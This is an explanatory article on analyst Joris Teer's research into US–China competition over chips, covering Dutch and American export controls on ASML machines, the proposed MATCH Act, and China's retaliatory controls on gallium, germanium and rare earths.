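# Joris Teer on US–China technology competition and transatlantic coordination on chips

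## Who is Joris Teer, and what does he study?

Joris Teer is a policy analyst who leads the work on economic security and technology at the EU's think tank for foreign and security policy, the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). He studies the contest between the United States and China over chips and the machines and raw materials needed to make them. He approaches it from the perspective of Europe, which builds some of the most important machines and relies on China for many of the materials. Washington and Beijing both use such dependencies to pressure others, and Teer examines how exposed Europe is to pressure from either and what it could do about it.

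Before joining EUISS, he worked as a China and strategic foresight analyst at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. He has been lead author of reports on East Asian security, raw materials and chips for the lower house of the Dutch parliament and the ministries of Economic Affairs, Defence and Foreign Affairs. He is also writing a doctorate part-time at the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. According to his EUISS profile page, *Joris Teer*, it is about the growing use of "weaponized interdependence" by China and the US, and what this means for the EU. Political scientists use that phrase to describe how states that control a hub in an economic network use it against those who depend on it.

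### The works, and who pays for them

EUISS is an autonomous EU agency funded by the member states, and it describes itself as intellectually independent. Much of Teer's writing on chips appeared through a separate project, the Chips Diplomacy Support Initiative (CHIPDIPLO), where he is a senior advisor. Four think tanks run the project. Institut Montaigne in Paris coordinates it, and the other three are EUISS, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies in Bratislava, and the Brussels centre where Teer is writing his doctorate. According to EUISS, 90% of the funding comes from DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, and the project's first phase ends in September 2026.

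The Commission is also one of the project's main audiences. CHIPDIPLO (2025) promised it regular briefings, alongside policy papers, closed-door dialogues and table-top exercises. Some ideas the papers examine would give the Commission more power over exports, so the funding is worth keeping in mind. The papers carry the usual notice that their views do not necessarily reflect those of the EU. Teer also criticises Brussels, for instance for announcing a raw materials plan without committing the money to carry it out.

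Five works matter most here, in order of publication:

- Teer (2025), in *Semiconductors*, published in September, reports how representatives of European chip companies and research organisations judged four possible futures for the rules on technology sales to China.
- Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, a four-page brief from December, argues in his own name that Chinese pressure has pushed Washington into "G2" bargaining, his term for deals struck between the two capitals alone.
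- CHIPDIPLO's *Autonomy or Indispensability* (2025), which Teer wrote with Riccardo Bosticco and Antonio Calcara and which also appeared in December, presents a workshop on whether Europe should secure its own chip supply or make others depend on its technology.
- Teer (2026), in *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon*, a long study from May in EUISS's Chaillot Paper series, explains in his own name how China came to dominate these materials and how Europe could respond.
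- Teer (2026), in *The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey*, written with Pierre Sel and published in July, presents the scores that 55 respondents gave to twenty threats to Europe's chip supply and chip industry.

Teer gives his own views in the brief and the raw materials study, although the study also draws on interviews with 55 experts, officials and industry representatives. The two workshop papers mostly report participants' views. Both use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey, discuss the results and answer again. Thirteen people from ten companies and research organisations attended the workshop for the September 2025 paper, and nine completed the final survey. Their scores show what a small group of insiders expects and are not a forecast by Teer. He did shape the options they considered, since three of the four scenarios build on an exercise he had developed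 at HCSS, in a report for the Dutch Ministry of Defence on keeping European AI-related innovations out of China's armed forces.

### From raw material to AI chip

Companies design chips, fabricate them on thin discs called wafers, and then assemble and test them. Teer's work covers two groups of chips. AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, H20 and H200, train or run AI models, and the best of them can only be made in the most advanced factories. Legacy chips, which he also calls foundational chips, are made with older processes and go into cars, industrial machines, power grids and weapons. Each one brings in little money, but a car plant can't run without them. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) puts the EU's share of world chip production at less than 10% and forecasts that AI-related chips will make up more than 70% of the market by 2030.

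Europe's strength is in chipmaking machines. The central step in making chips is lithography, in which a machine projects light through a plate carrying the circuit pattern to print that pattern on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer circuits. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which are used to make the most advanced chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older and come in several grades. Most of the argument between governments has been about the best grade, "immersion" DUV, because factories can use it to make both ordinary and fairly advanced chips. It has been in commercial use since the mid-2000s. In *Tech War 2.0*, Teer puts the share of the world's chips that depend on ASML's machines at roughly 90%.

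Customers still rely on ASML after a sale because lithography machines need maintenance and spare parts, known as servicing, for as long as they run. A government that blocks sales of new machines limits how much production a Chinese factory can add. If it also bans servicing, it can take existing production offline. Teer cautions that this effect lasts only until Chinese firms learn to run the machines without ASML's help, which some of the industry representatives at his workshop expected them to manage for DUV machines.

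China's leverage lies further up the supply chain, where companies refine raw materials. Three of these materials matter most for chips, and each enters production at a different point.

Most chips, including AI processors, are made on silicon wafers, but some are made on wafers that contain gallium. Manufacturers use gallium arsenide wafers for the chips in mobile phones, Wi-Fi and guided munitions, and gallium nitride for chargers, radar and, increasingly, data centre power electronics. China refined practically all of the world's low-purity gallium in 2025.

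Germanium is used after the chip is finished, in the optical fibres that connect server racks inside data centres and link continents. Cable makers add it to the glass so that signals do not fade over long distances. Teer puts China's share of germanium refining at 74% for 2024. A chart in *Tech War 2.0* had shown 94%, but that was a five-year average from partly different sources. Companies report too little about their output for a firm figure.

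The lithography systems used to make chips contain rare earths, a group of 17 related metals. Rare earths are used mainly in permanent magnets, which keep their magnetism without a power supply and drive all kinds of motors. China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths, refines about 91% and makes 94% of the magnets. It also refines close to 100% of the heavy rare earths, which make magnets resistant to heat. Chinese factories need ASML's machines, but the makers of such machines also need materials that China refines.

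### The legal tools

An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, some forty states agree on a common list of arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member government applies the list through its own law and issues its own licences. Teer describes the arrangement as still the foundation of European export control. When he writes of a "post-Wassenaar world", he means that American and Chinese restrictions now go far beyond that list.

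The United States has two further instruments, the Entity List and the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutes to which exporters may not sell controlled items without a licence from the Department of Commerce. In December 2022, for example, the department added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced maker of lithography machines, for acquiring American items in support of China's military modernisation. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology, so a chip from a Taiwanese factory can need an American licence before it goes to China. This rule is the main form of what Teer calls extraterritorial control, in which one state restricts sales by companies in other states.

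The strictness of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat applications. They can judge them "case by case" or apply a "presumption of denial", which in practice amounts to a ban. A government can switch between the two without publishing a new rule.

The EU has a common list of dual-use items, but each member state's government decides on export licences for its own companies. Officials in Brussels could not grant or refuse ASML a licence for China, so American officials who wanted to keep Dutch machines out of Chinese factories had to persuade the Dutch government or bypass it with extraterritorial rules.

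### American and Dutch controls up to January 2025

Teer dates the shift in American policy toward China to 2017, when the first Trump administration gave up four decades of "strategic engagement". In its National Security Strategy that year, the administration declared the return of great power competition and called for curbs on the loss of technology to foreign rivals. It then banned sales of American and partner technology to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and related firms. It also listed chip developers, research institutes with links to China's armed forces, and companies that it suspected of helping with surveillance in Xinjiang. The administration aimed these measures at particular buyers. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China, and it has granted none since.

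Under President Biden, the target became China as a whole. In September 2022 his National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must maintain "as large a lead as possible" in foundational technologies. Teer uses the phrase as shorthand for the doctrine of those years. This goal was more demanding than keeping a fixed lead, because every Chinese advance became a reason for further controls.

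The rules followed on 7 October 2022. The fullest account of their logic is *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The rules set performance thresholds for chips. For logic chips, which include AI processors, the threshold was the 16-nanometre generation (a smaller number means a newer process). The rules placed a presumption of denial on sales to Chinese companies of eleven types of equipment used only to make chips at or beyond the thresholds. Equipment that can make both old and new chips remained available, but only to factories that did not produce advanced chips. The restrictions also covered components and expert advice.

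The United States took a risk by acting alone at first. CSIS estimated that China would have needed decades to replace the missing American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In that case, American firms would have lost sales for almost nothing. In late January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement with the United States, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding". People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the two countries had accepted both of Washington's main requests: they would restrict their advanced lithography machines, and their companies would not replace American suppliers that had withdrawn. Later that year, the Dutch government imposed export controls on certain DUV machines. Teer notes that these measures can extend to servicing and spare parts, which gives The Hague, "and by extension Washington",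 leverage over factories already in operation.

The Biden administration widened its own controls again in October 2023. By the time it left office, it had blocked sales to China of leading AI chips, advanced memory chips, lithography and other chipmaking equipment, and design software. In its last weeks, it announced a framework that sorted all countries into three tiers and limited how many American-designed AI chips they could import. The second Trump administration rescinded the framework but kept the ban on leading AI chips for countries in the lowest tier, including China. Members of Congress have since tried to align allied rules on chipmaking equipment with American ones through a 2026 bill, the MATCH Act.

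### Why control AI hardware?

Both administrations justified the controls as a matter of national security. Their reasoning, as Teer reports it in *Tech War 2.0*, linked technology to Taiwan. The controls were primarily meant to stop China from gaining leadership in AI and other emerging technologies, because such leadership would help the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, close the military-technological gap with the United States. Elsewhere he and Sel cite the role of AI chips in command and control systems as an example, and he also mentions better battlefield sensors and more autonomous drones. Dominating the industries that grow out of these technologies could also help China close the gap by allowing it to outspend the United States, including on defence.

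The argument matters most for Taiwan, where China's forces already have the advantages of proximity, scale and industrial capacity. The United States and its partners rely on a technological edge to offset these advantages. If that edge shrinks, Beijing would expect to lose less by attacking, and deterrence would weaken.

This explains why the US government cares about a Dutch machine. In 2021, a US government commission on AI recommended that the allies deny China both EUV and immersion DUV equipment, to hold back its production of chips at 16 nanometres and below, which are the most useful for advanced AI. The commission also expected this to make it harder for Chinese firms to repair or replace the equipment they already had. The US government formally justified the October 2022 rules differently, emphasising China's nuclear weapons and missile programmes, because many export control powers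 apply only to weapons of mass destruction, as CSIS points out.

Teer also makes this case himself. He writes of a "joint European-American interest in preventing China from closing the military-technological gap", and he objects to the later relaxation of US controls partly for that reason. But the brief covers the whole chain of reasoning in one paragraph and does not estimate how far a given control slows Chinese AI, or how much that slowdown would weaken China's forces. The industry representatives at his April 2025 workshop were doubtful, and gave even the strictest regime they considered only 5 out of 10 for keeping Western technology from strengthening China's military.

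## Who decides which chip technology Europe may sell to China?

The Dutch government grants ASML's export licences, but the people who apply for such licences doubt that European governments are in charge. At Teer's workshop on 9 April 2025, thirteen lawyers, directors and compliance specialists from the European chip sector expected Washington to write the rules they would face in January 2029, at the end of President Trump's second term.

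### Four scenarios for January 2029

The participants scored four possible technology transfer regimes before and after a three-hour discussion. A regime here means the whole set of rules on exports, investment and research ties that govern how technology reaches another country.

The first scenario is an expanding patchwork of US controls. The Trump administration finds negotiating with allies too slow and regulates their companies directly. It stops European firms from servicing immersion DUV machines already in China and from selling China older lithography machines, specialised lenses, lasers and wafers. By 2027, European research institutes must choose between their Chinese and American partners.

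In Fortress Europe, the member states hand these decisions to a new EU agency. The EU hires hundreds of specialists, blocks both Chinese and American takeovers in sensitive fields, and consults Washington only after agreeing internally. When the United States tries in late 2028 to ban the servicing of almost all chipmaking equipment in China, the Commission encourages European companies to ignore the ban.

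CoCom2.0 is named after the committee through which Western states restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union. Alarmed by China's progress with military AI, the United States, most EU members and their Asian partners set up a joint committee through the G7. It bans sales to China of nearly all the kinds of technology that its members already withhold from Russia.

In the US–China Grand Bargain scenario, Trump first tightens export controls to gain leverage. In late 2026 he drops every control added since January 2025 in exchange for Chinese promises to buy more American goods. Chinese companies then choose American chips over European ones.

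The table gives the average scores out of 10 from the nine people who completed the final survey. The text of Teer's paper swaps or misstates a few scores, but the paper's table matches the individual answers in the appendix.

| Scenario | Likely by January 2029 | In the EU's interest | Keeps technology from China's military | Safe for European competitiveness | EU leverage over Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
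| Expanding US controls | 7.89 | 2.78 | 4.44 | 2.89 | 2.11 |
| Fortress Europe | 3.22 | 6.44 | 4.00 | 5.22 | 4.89 |
| CoCom2.0 | 3.44 | 5.55 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| US–China Grand Bargain | 4.89 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 3.44 | 2.56 |

The participants thought the two worst outcomes for Europe were also the two most likely. There were only nine of them, so their individual answers are worth checking. All nine considered expanding US controls both likelier than Fortress Europe and worse for the EU, and all rated the likelihood of expanding US controls at 7 or higher. The preference for Fortress Europe over CoCom2.0 was much weaker. Four people rated the two equally desirable, and two others account for nearly all of the difference. Ratings of the likelihood of a Grand Bargain ranged from 2 to 8, so the average is not very informative.

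Nobody proposed a fifth scenario, and Teer concludes from this that the participants expected one of these four to come true. That conclusion is too strong, because they had studied the four in advance and the survey had no way to score a mixture.

### Why European companies obey American rules

The participants saw no way for their companies to escape American controls. European chip companies sell in the United States, use American technology and patents, and trade in dollars. Even without these ties, they would risk heavy fines or criminal prosecution if they broke US law.

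Participants expected most companies to comply with an American rule even if the Commission told them to ignore it. They had little faith in the EU's blocking statute either, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The EU updated that law in 2018 to protect trade with Iran after the United States reimposed sanctions, but large European companies left Iran anyway. The participants also doubted that Europe could win concessions by threatening to withhold chip technology from the United States or by moving closer to China, noting that Europe still relies on American weapons and on NATO.

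These answers came from people whose job is to keep their employers out of legal trouble, so they are likely to be cautious. But a board would also ask these people before defying an American rule.

Europe has few officials who could run its own export control regime. Participants said that in some member states only "a handful" work on export controls, investment screening and research security. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, employs hundreds. Member states have also shown little interest in moving these decisions to the EU level. Several participants thought only a severe shock would change that, such as a blockade of Taiwan combined with an American withdrawal from NATO.

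### Why exporters might prefer stricter rules

CoCom2.0 would ban far more exports than the Grand Bargain, yet the participants considered it slightly less dangerous for their companies, partly because it would be more predictable. Under expanding US controls, a company may have to redesign products and production lines whenever Washington issues a new rule, and Washington may restrict European sales more tightly than American ones. Under CoCom2.0, companies could argue to a joint committee with its own experts that a particular product does not help China's military. The committee would also replace some of the many national control lists they now have to follow.

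The other reason is competition from China. Participants described the Chinese market as a "must have" for most European chip firms, but several said these firms had been losing sales there for years because Beijing supports domestic suppliers. They expected Chinese firms to use the revenue from a protected home market to undercut European firms elsewhere. Loosening export controls would do nothing about this, but a coalition of trusted countries could offer a large alternative market and keep out Chinese products sold below market price.

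The participants therefore supported stricter controls on the condition that governments protect their companies from Chinese competition. The companies would benefit directly from this protection, while carmakers and other chip buyers, who were not at the workshop, would probably pay more. The participants' preference for predictable rules is more credible because it goes against their short-term interest in selling to China.

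### Do controls on AI hardware work?

The participants doubted that any of the four regimes would do much to hold China back, and their doubts grew during the workshop. Their score for how well expanding US controls would keep Western technology from China's military fell from 5.9 beforehand to 4.44 afterwards. The Grand Bargain, which would return controls to their level of January 2025, scored only 2.55, so the participants in effect gave low marks to the controls President Biden left behind.

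One reason was that Huawei had continued to improve its chip production despite American efforts since the late 2010s to cut it off. Another was that banned goods could reach China through third countries, for instance in Southeast Asia. Some participants accepted that controls slow China down at first, but argued that the controls also lead China to put state money into domestic toolmakers, which helps it catch up later. One participant expected China to build its own EUV machines within ten years. Participants also admitted that reliable information about China's progress is scarce.

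One participant cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as proof that Chinese firms find other ways to innovate when their access to computing power is limited. DeepSeek is an example of this only if its access was in fact limited, which would suggest that the controls had some effect. Teer also assumes they have some effect, since he objects to Washington relaxing them.

These examples cannot show what China would have achieved without the controls. Huawei might have advanced faster. Nor would a shortage of advanced chips in China prove that the controls caused it, because Chinese chipmakers might have lagged even with free access to ASML's machines. The controls have plausibly slowed the development of Chinese AI hardware, but it is unknown by how much, or whether this has weakened China's armed forces.

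### What the MATCH Act would require of ASML

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill that would do much of what the workshop participants had feared. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), American officials would have 60 days to list the chipmaking equipment that China cannot yet produce well enough or in large enough volumes for itself. Allied countries that make such equipment would have 150 days to stop selling it to China. Officials could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not acted, the Commerce Department would impose the ban on that country's companies.

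The list must include every immersion DUV machine. It could also include ASML's older "dry" machines, unless officials find that Chinese firms already make enough comparable ones. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China.

ASML would also have to stop servicing listed machines in Chinese-owned factories. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. This makes it much harsher than a ban on new sales.

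The bill would reach a Dutch company by extending American jurisdiction to products with any American content and to products containing chips presumably made with American technology. Almost any modern machine meets that test. Washington could also restrict what ASML does with essential American components, so the company could not easily defy the ban even if the Dutch government wanted it to.

The original House and Senate texts differ on how automatically American rules would take effect. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), they apply if an ally misses the deadline, and the law expires after five years. The Senate text has no expiry date, but it requires officials to certify first that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. This requirement would give a reluctant administration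 more room to hold back.

### Gaps, burdens and legacy chips

The sponsors argue that China is exploiting gaps in the current controls, the same problem that led Washington to seek Dutch and Japanese cooperation in 2023. The bill's stated aims include reducing circumvention and creating a "level global playing field," so that American toolmakers do not carry a heavier burden than their foreign rivals. The sponsors also say that AI is transforming military affairs and that a diplomatic agreement is the best and most lasting solution.

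Teer told the Belgian magazine *Knack*, in remarks summarised by EUISS, that Congress also hopes to curb China's growing share of the world market for legacy chips by blocking more exports from ASML and other Dutch toolmakers. He called legacy chips "the nervous system of the global economy".

The sponsors' stated reasons all concern advanced chips, including their use in military AI, but the bill's provisions also support Teer's reading. Immersion DUV machines can make both advanced and less advanced chips. The bill also bars sales to every factory owned by certain companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, whether or not that factory makes advanced chips. A Chinese plant that makes chips for cars could lose its supplier if the bill became law.

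### The European response

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June, and its opposition hardened in November. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He would be nearly right if officials put the dry machines on the list, because foreign-owned factories would then be almost the only customers left.

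If the bill passes, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). It would also work with the EU to limit the damage and consider countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times* that cites Reuters. But The Hague has given way before. It criticised American restrictions in 2023, yet introduced its own controls on ASML the same year and has tightened them several times since.

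At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Germany has its own stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and insisted that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage".

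Šefčovič's last point does not fully answer the sponsors. Leakage means banned goods reach China anyway. The sponsors' main complaint is about goods that European governments still allow companies to sell, so a gap could exist even without leakage.

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. JPMorgan expects the controls to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese news report. One Dutch member of parliament described the effect in stronger terms, calling the bill "disastrous" for the company. Demand for AI chips gives ASML some protection, and it had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

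As of 5 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Members of Congress were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and hoped for a final vote before the holiday recess. 葉 reported, citing a senior European official, that the White House had told the EU the initiative came from Congress alone.

### Which scenario is coming true?

Events so far match parts of all four scenarios. The MATCH Act comes closest to the scenario of expanding US controls, which the participants considered most likely. But in that scenario, the administration imposed ad hoc rules on its allies. Congress is the one pushing for the MATCH Act, and the White House has kept its distance.

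Meanwhile, the administration has relaxed controls on some American AI chips in its dealings with Beijing, which resembles Teer's Grand Bargain scenario. His scenarios treated tightening and relaxation separately or in sequence. If the bill passes, Europe could face both at once, with Washington allowing Nvidia to sell more to China while forcing ASML to sell less. Participants had warned of such unequal treatment.

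Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, faintly resembles CoCom2.0. Sjoerdsma signed a declaration joining it in June, the same week he lobbied against the bill. But *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a partnership on supply chains, not a joint committee that decides on export licences.

Fortress Europe remains the most distant scenario. The bill's ban on servicing is close to what the United States attempts in that scenario in late 2028, but it has come two years early, and the EU has no agency to respond. The Dutch have sought support from Brussels without offering to give up their powers. In Beijing on 25 November, foreign minister Tom Berendsen said the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash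 over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). He was objecting to American interference, but the same principle would also conflict with giving a European agency the final say over ASML's exports.

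## How does China retaliate, and what has it gained?

The United States and its allies withhold technology that China cannot yet make well enough for itself, and China has responded by withholding cheap materials that other countries have mostly stopped producing. Teer made this argument in *Tech War 2.0* and developed it in *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon*. Gallium, germanium and rare earths earn their producers little, but many industries cannot do without them. Teer finds that China does over 70% of the world's mining or refining for 17 of the 34 raw materials the EU lists as critical.

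He thinks this gives China the stronger position. American controls have made it harder for Chinese firms to produce the best AI chips, but Chinese industry can still get the simpler chips it mostly runs on. A magnet shortage can stop a European or American car plant within months.

China's dominance is fairly recent. In 1990, Western countries still did most of the world's rare earth mining and almost 90% of its gallium refining. Since then, the Chinese government has subsidised producers, set high production targets and built up stockpiles. Teer cites an estimate that state support for rare earth production totalled $9–10 billion between 2010 and 2019. State-owned companies can keep producing at prices that would bankrupt a private competitor, so few investors will pay for refineries elsewhere. Beijing has also banned exports of several rare earth processing technologies since 2008, long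 before the Netherlands restricted ASML's machines.

### Controls and counter-controls

Since 2023, Beijing has often announced new export controls within days of an American move. The table follows Teer's chronology.

| American action | Chinese announcement | What China began to control |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023: chip controls with the Netherlands and Japan | 3 July 2023 | Gallium, germanium |
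| 17 October 2023: wider chip controls | 20 October 2023 | Graphite |
| None listed | 15 August 2024 | Antimony |
| 1 February 2025: extra 10% tariff on Chinese goods | 4 February 2025 | Bismuth, indium, molybdenum, tellurium, tungsten |
| 2 April 2025: "reciprocal" tariffs | 4 April 2025 | Seven rare earths and some magnets |
| 29 September 2025: Affiliates Rule | 9 October 2025 | More rare earths, battery technology, some foreign-made goods |

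The Affiliates Rule extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List.

Some of China's measures were not direct retaliation. Teer lists no US action that prompted the antimony controls or China's October 2024 requirement that its rare earth companies record their sales. China was therefore preparing to control this trade before Trump won the 2024 election.

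China's licence requirements cover exports to every country, although the Netherlands is the only EU country that joined the American chip controls. Teer says this is because controls on the United States alone would have leaked. Traders in other countries could have re-exported the materials, and American manufacturers often buy Japanese or European components made from those materials.

### What Beijing gains from licensing

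China's Ministry of Commerce can approve a licence application quickly, reject it or leave it pending for months. Teer argues that this discretion benefits Beijing even while materials keep flowing.

One gain for China is the information its licensing regime gives officials. Companies have had to submit production data, photographs of their facilities, customer names and transaction histories, and in some cases pictures of sensitive parts such as drone motors. Teer fears that China will use this to copy products and find weak points in European defence supply chains. *The China chokepoints nobody's watching*, by the consultancy Trivium China, also describes the regime as a surveillance system. When the EU tells Beijing which deliveries are most urgent, it also reveals which companies it considers most important, which may make the problem worse.

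Evidence on whether companies share this fear is mixed. In November 2025, the EU Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed 131 member companies, of which 75 were affected by Chinese controls or expected to be. Among the affected companies, only 11% worried about disclosing sensitive intellectual property. More complained about delays, and 40% reported waiting more than two extra months for deliveries.

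Licensing also lets Beijing ration supply. A few dozen European companies have suppliers with "general licences", which cover a year of shipments. Even these companies may import no more in a year than their annual average for the previous three years, and no more than a quarter of that amount in any three months. A company that bought 9,000 kg of magnets over three years could import at most 3,000 kg in 2026, and at most 750 kg per quarter. This prevents stockpiling and makes it hard for a growing company to expand outside China. If it produces in China, it faces no such limit, because it can export finished engines or cars without the licence required for magnets. In the Chamber's survey, 11% of affected companies planned to produce more in China with their existing capacity, and 4% planned to invest in new capacity there.

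According to Teer, Beijing refuses all licences for military use. Reports of the damage are scattered, partly because arms manufacturers have reasons to hide shortages from customers and investors. In the summer of 2025, the head of Leonardo DRS, an American subsidiary of an Italian defence company, said it was using up its safety stock of germanium. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall had enough rare earths for about a year. China may also cut off chipmakers and wafer producers if even a small part of their output goes to defence companies.

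Finally, Beijing can link rare earth licences to unrelated disputes. Before the EU–China summit in July 2025, it suggested it could approve licences faster while seeking an end to EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars and access to more advanced ASML machines. The EU had wanted to discuss Chinese subsidies and support for Russia, but rare earths took over the agenda. EUISS quotes Teer as saying that the controls hang over every EU negotiation with Beijing.

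### From the April licences to Busan

China imposed its most consequential controls on 4 April 2025, when it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and some of the magnets made with them. Exports to almost all countries then fell sharply. An unpublished EU Chamber survey covered 141 licence requests, of which Beijing had approved only 19 by early September. The companies surveyed reported seven production stoppages in August and expected 46 more in September. The size of the fall in exports is less certain for some other materials. One expert told Teer that Chinese and European trade figures for gallium and germanium in 2025 showed "irreconcilable differences".

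In the same month, the US government restricted Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier American limits. It told Nvidia on 9 April that the chip would need an export licence, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report. Nvidia disclosed in a filing that the requirement became indefinite on 14 April and that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Teer's *Tech War 2.0* mistakenly dates the ban to February.

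Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip five days after China announced its rare earth licences, so the announcement alone did not make Washington more cautious. Washington reversed the restriction about three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then, the rare earth shortages had reached American factories. This sequence fits Teer's view that the loss of supply changed Washington's position. In return for permission to sell the H20, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of the revenue.

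According to Teer, Washington was also preparing much wider restrictions on ASML that spring. These would have covered many older machines, servicing and perhaps spare parts, and could have taken some Chinese chip production offline. In *Tech War 2.0* he writes that the measures appeared "imminent" in June, and in the later study he extends the period to May through September. The US government withdrew the plan after China reduced its rare earth exports.

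On 9 October, ten days after the Affiliates Rule, China announced extraterritorial controls of its own. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese material made up 0.1% or more of their value, or if anyone in the supply chain had used a single Chinese machine to make them. Beijing could then stop a Japanese company from selling Europe a magnet made with Australian ore refined in Malaysia. Chinese officials have not said whether the rules cover only components. On the broadest reading, Volkswagen could need Beijing's permission to ship a car to the United States. The International Energy Agency, which Teer cites, estimates that the rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

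Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States postponed the Affiliates Rule. In December, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the US government.

### Did China make Washington retreat?

How well the evidence supports Teer's claim that Chinese pressure pushed Washington into "G2" bargaining depends on the concession.

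The evidence that retaliation gained China something is strongest for the US Affiliates Rule. China responded to the rule within ten days, and both governments suspended their measures after the same meeting, which looks like a trade.

The ASML episode matters most to Europe, but the evidence for it is thin. Teer relies on conversations with industry representatives and policymakers, held in Brussels in May and June 2025 according to his brief. He cites no draft rule or official statement. These people may well have known that Washington was planning new restrictions, but they were less well placed to know why it dropped them.

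Lobbying explains the H200 offer at least as well as Chinese retaliation does. Trump made the offer after Busan, when China had already suspended its October rules, and Washington changed its licensing policy in January 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, that change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The administration was also divided, and before Busan its more hawkish members had only narrowly blocked Nvidia from selling China chips more advanced than the H20.

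Teer gives another reason for doubt when he writes that containing Chinese technology was "of little interest to President Trump personally". Trump might therefore have traded the controls away without a shortage of magnets, as he does in the Grand Bargain scenario from Teer's workshop. Teer answers that, because of the shortages, keeping the controls would harm the rebuilding of American industry, which Trump did care about. Carmakers had warned the White House that they might have to move production to China.

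The two explanations are compatible. The president gave up part of a policy he did not value much, probably because China had made it more disruptive to keep. But this makes the episode a weaker guide to the future than Teer suggests, because a government more committed to containment might put up with more disruption.

### The truce at the end of 2026

China has extended the truce for short periods. On 9 November 2026, the day before its suspension of the October rules was due to end, it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The two governments were still negotiating a longer trade deal.

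On 24 November, after another meeting between Trump and Xi, Beijing also extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension now runs until 27 January, but a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The licence requirements of April 2025 were never part of the truce and still apply, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. European companies that need magnets therefore still depend on Beijing's approval.

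Washington has begun to tighten its controls again. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy such chips had been able to rent computing time on them abroad. In May, Teer had counted a halt to all new American technology restrictions among Beijing's gains, but that halt has now ended. The rule does not take effect until mid-February, which leaves time to bargain over it. China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban eight days after the announcement.

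Nvidia has stopped shipping H200-class chips to China. It sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its interim chief executive said in November that it had no current plans for more, and gave no reason. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

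Beijing itself was holding back the H200 chips. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that exports had so far been "minimal". James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, around 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

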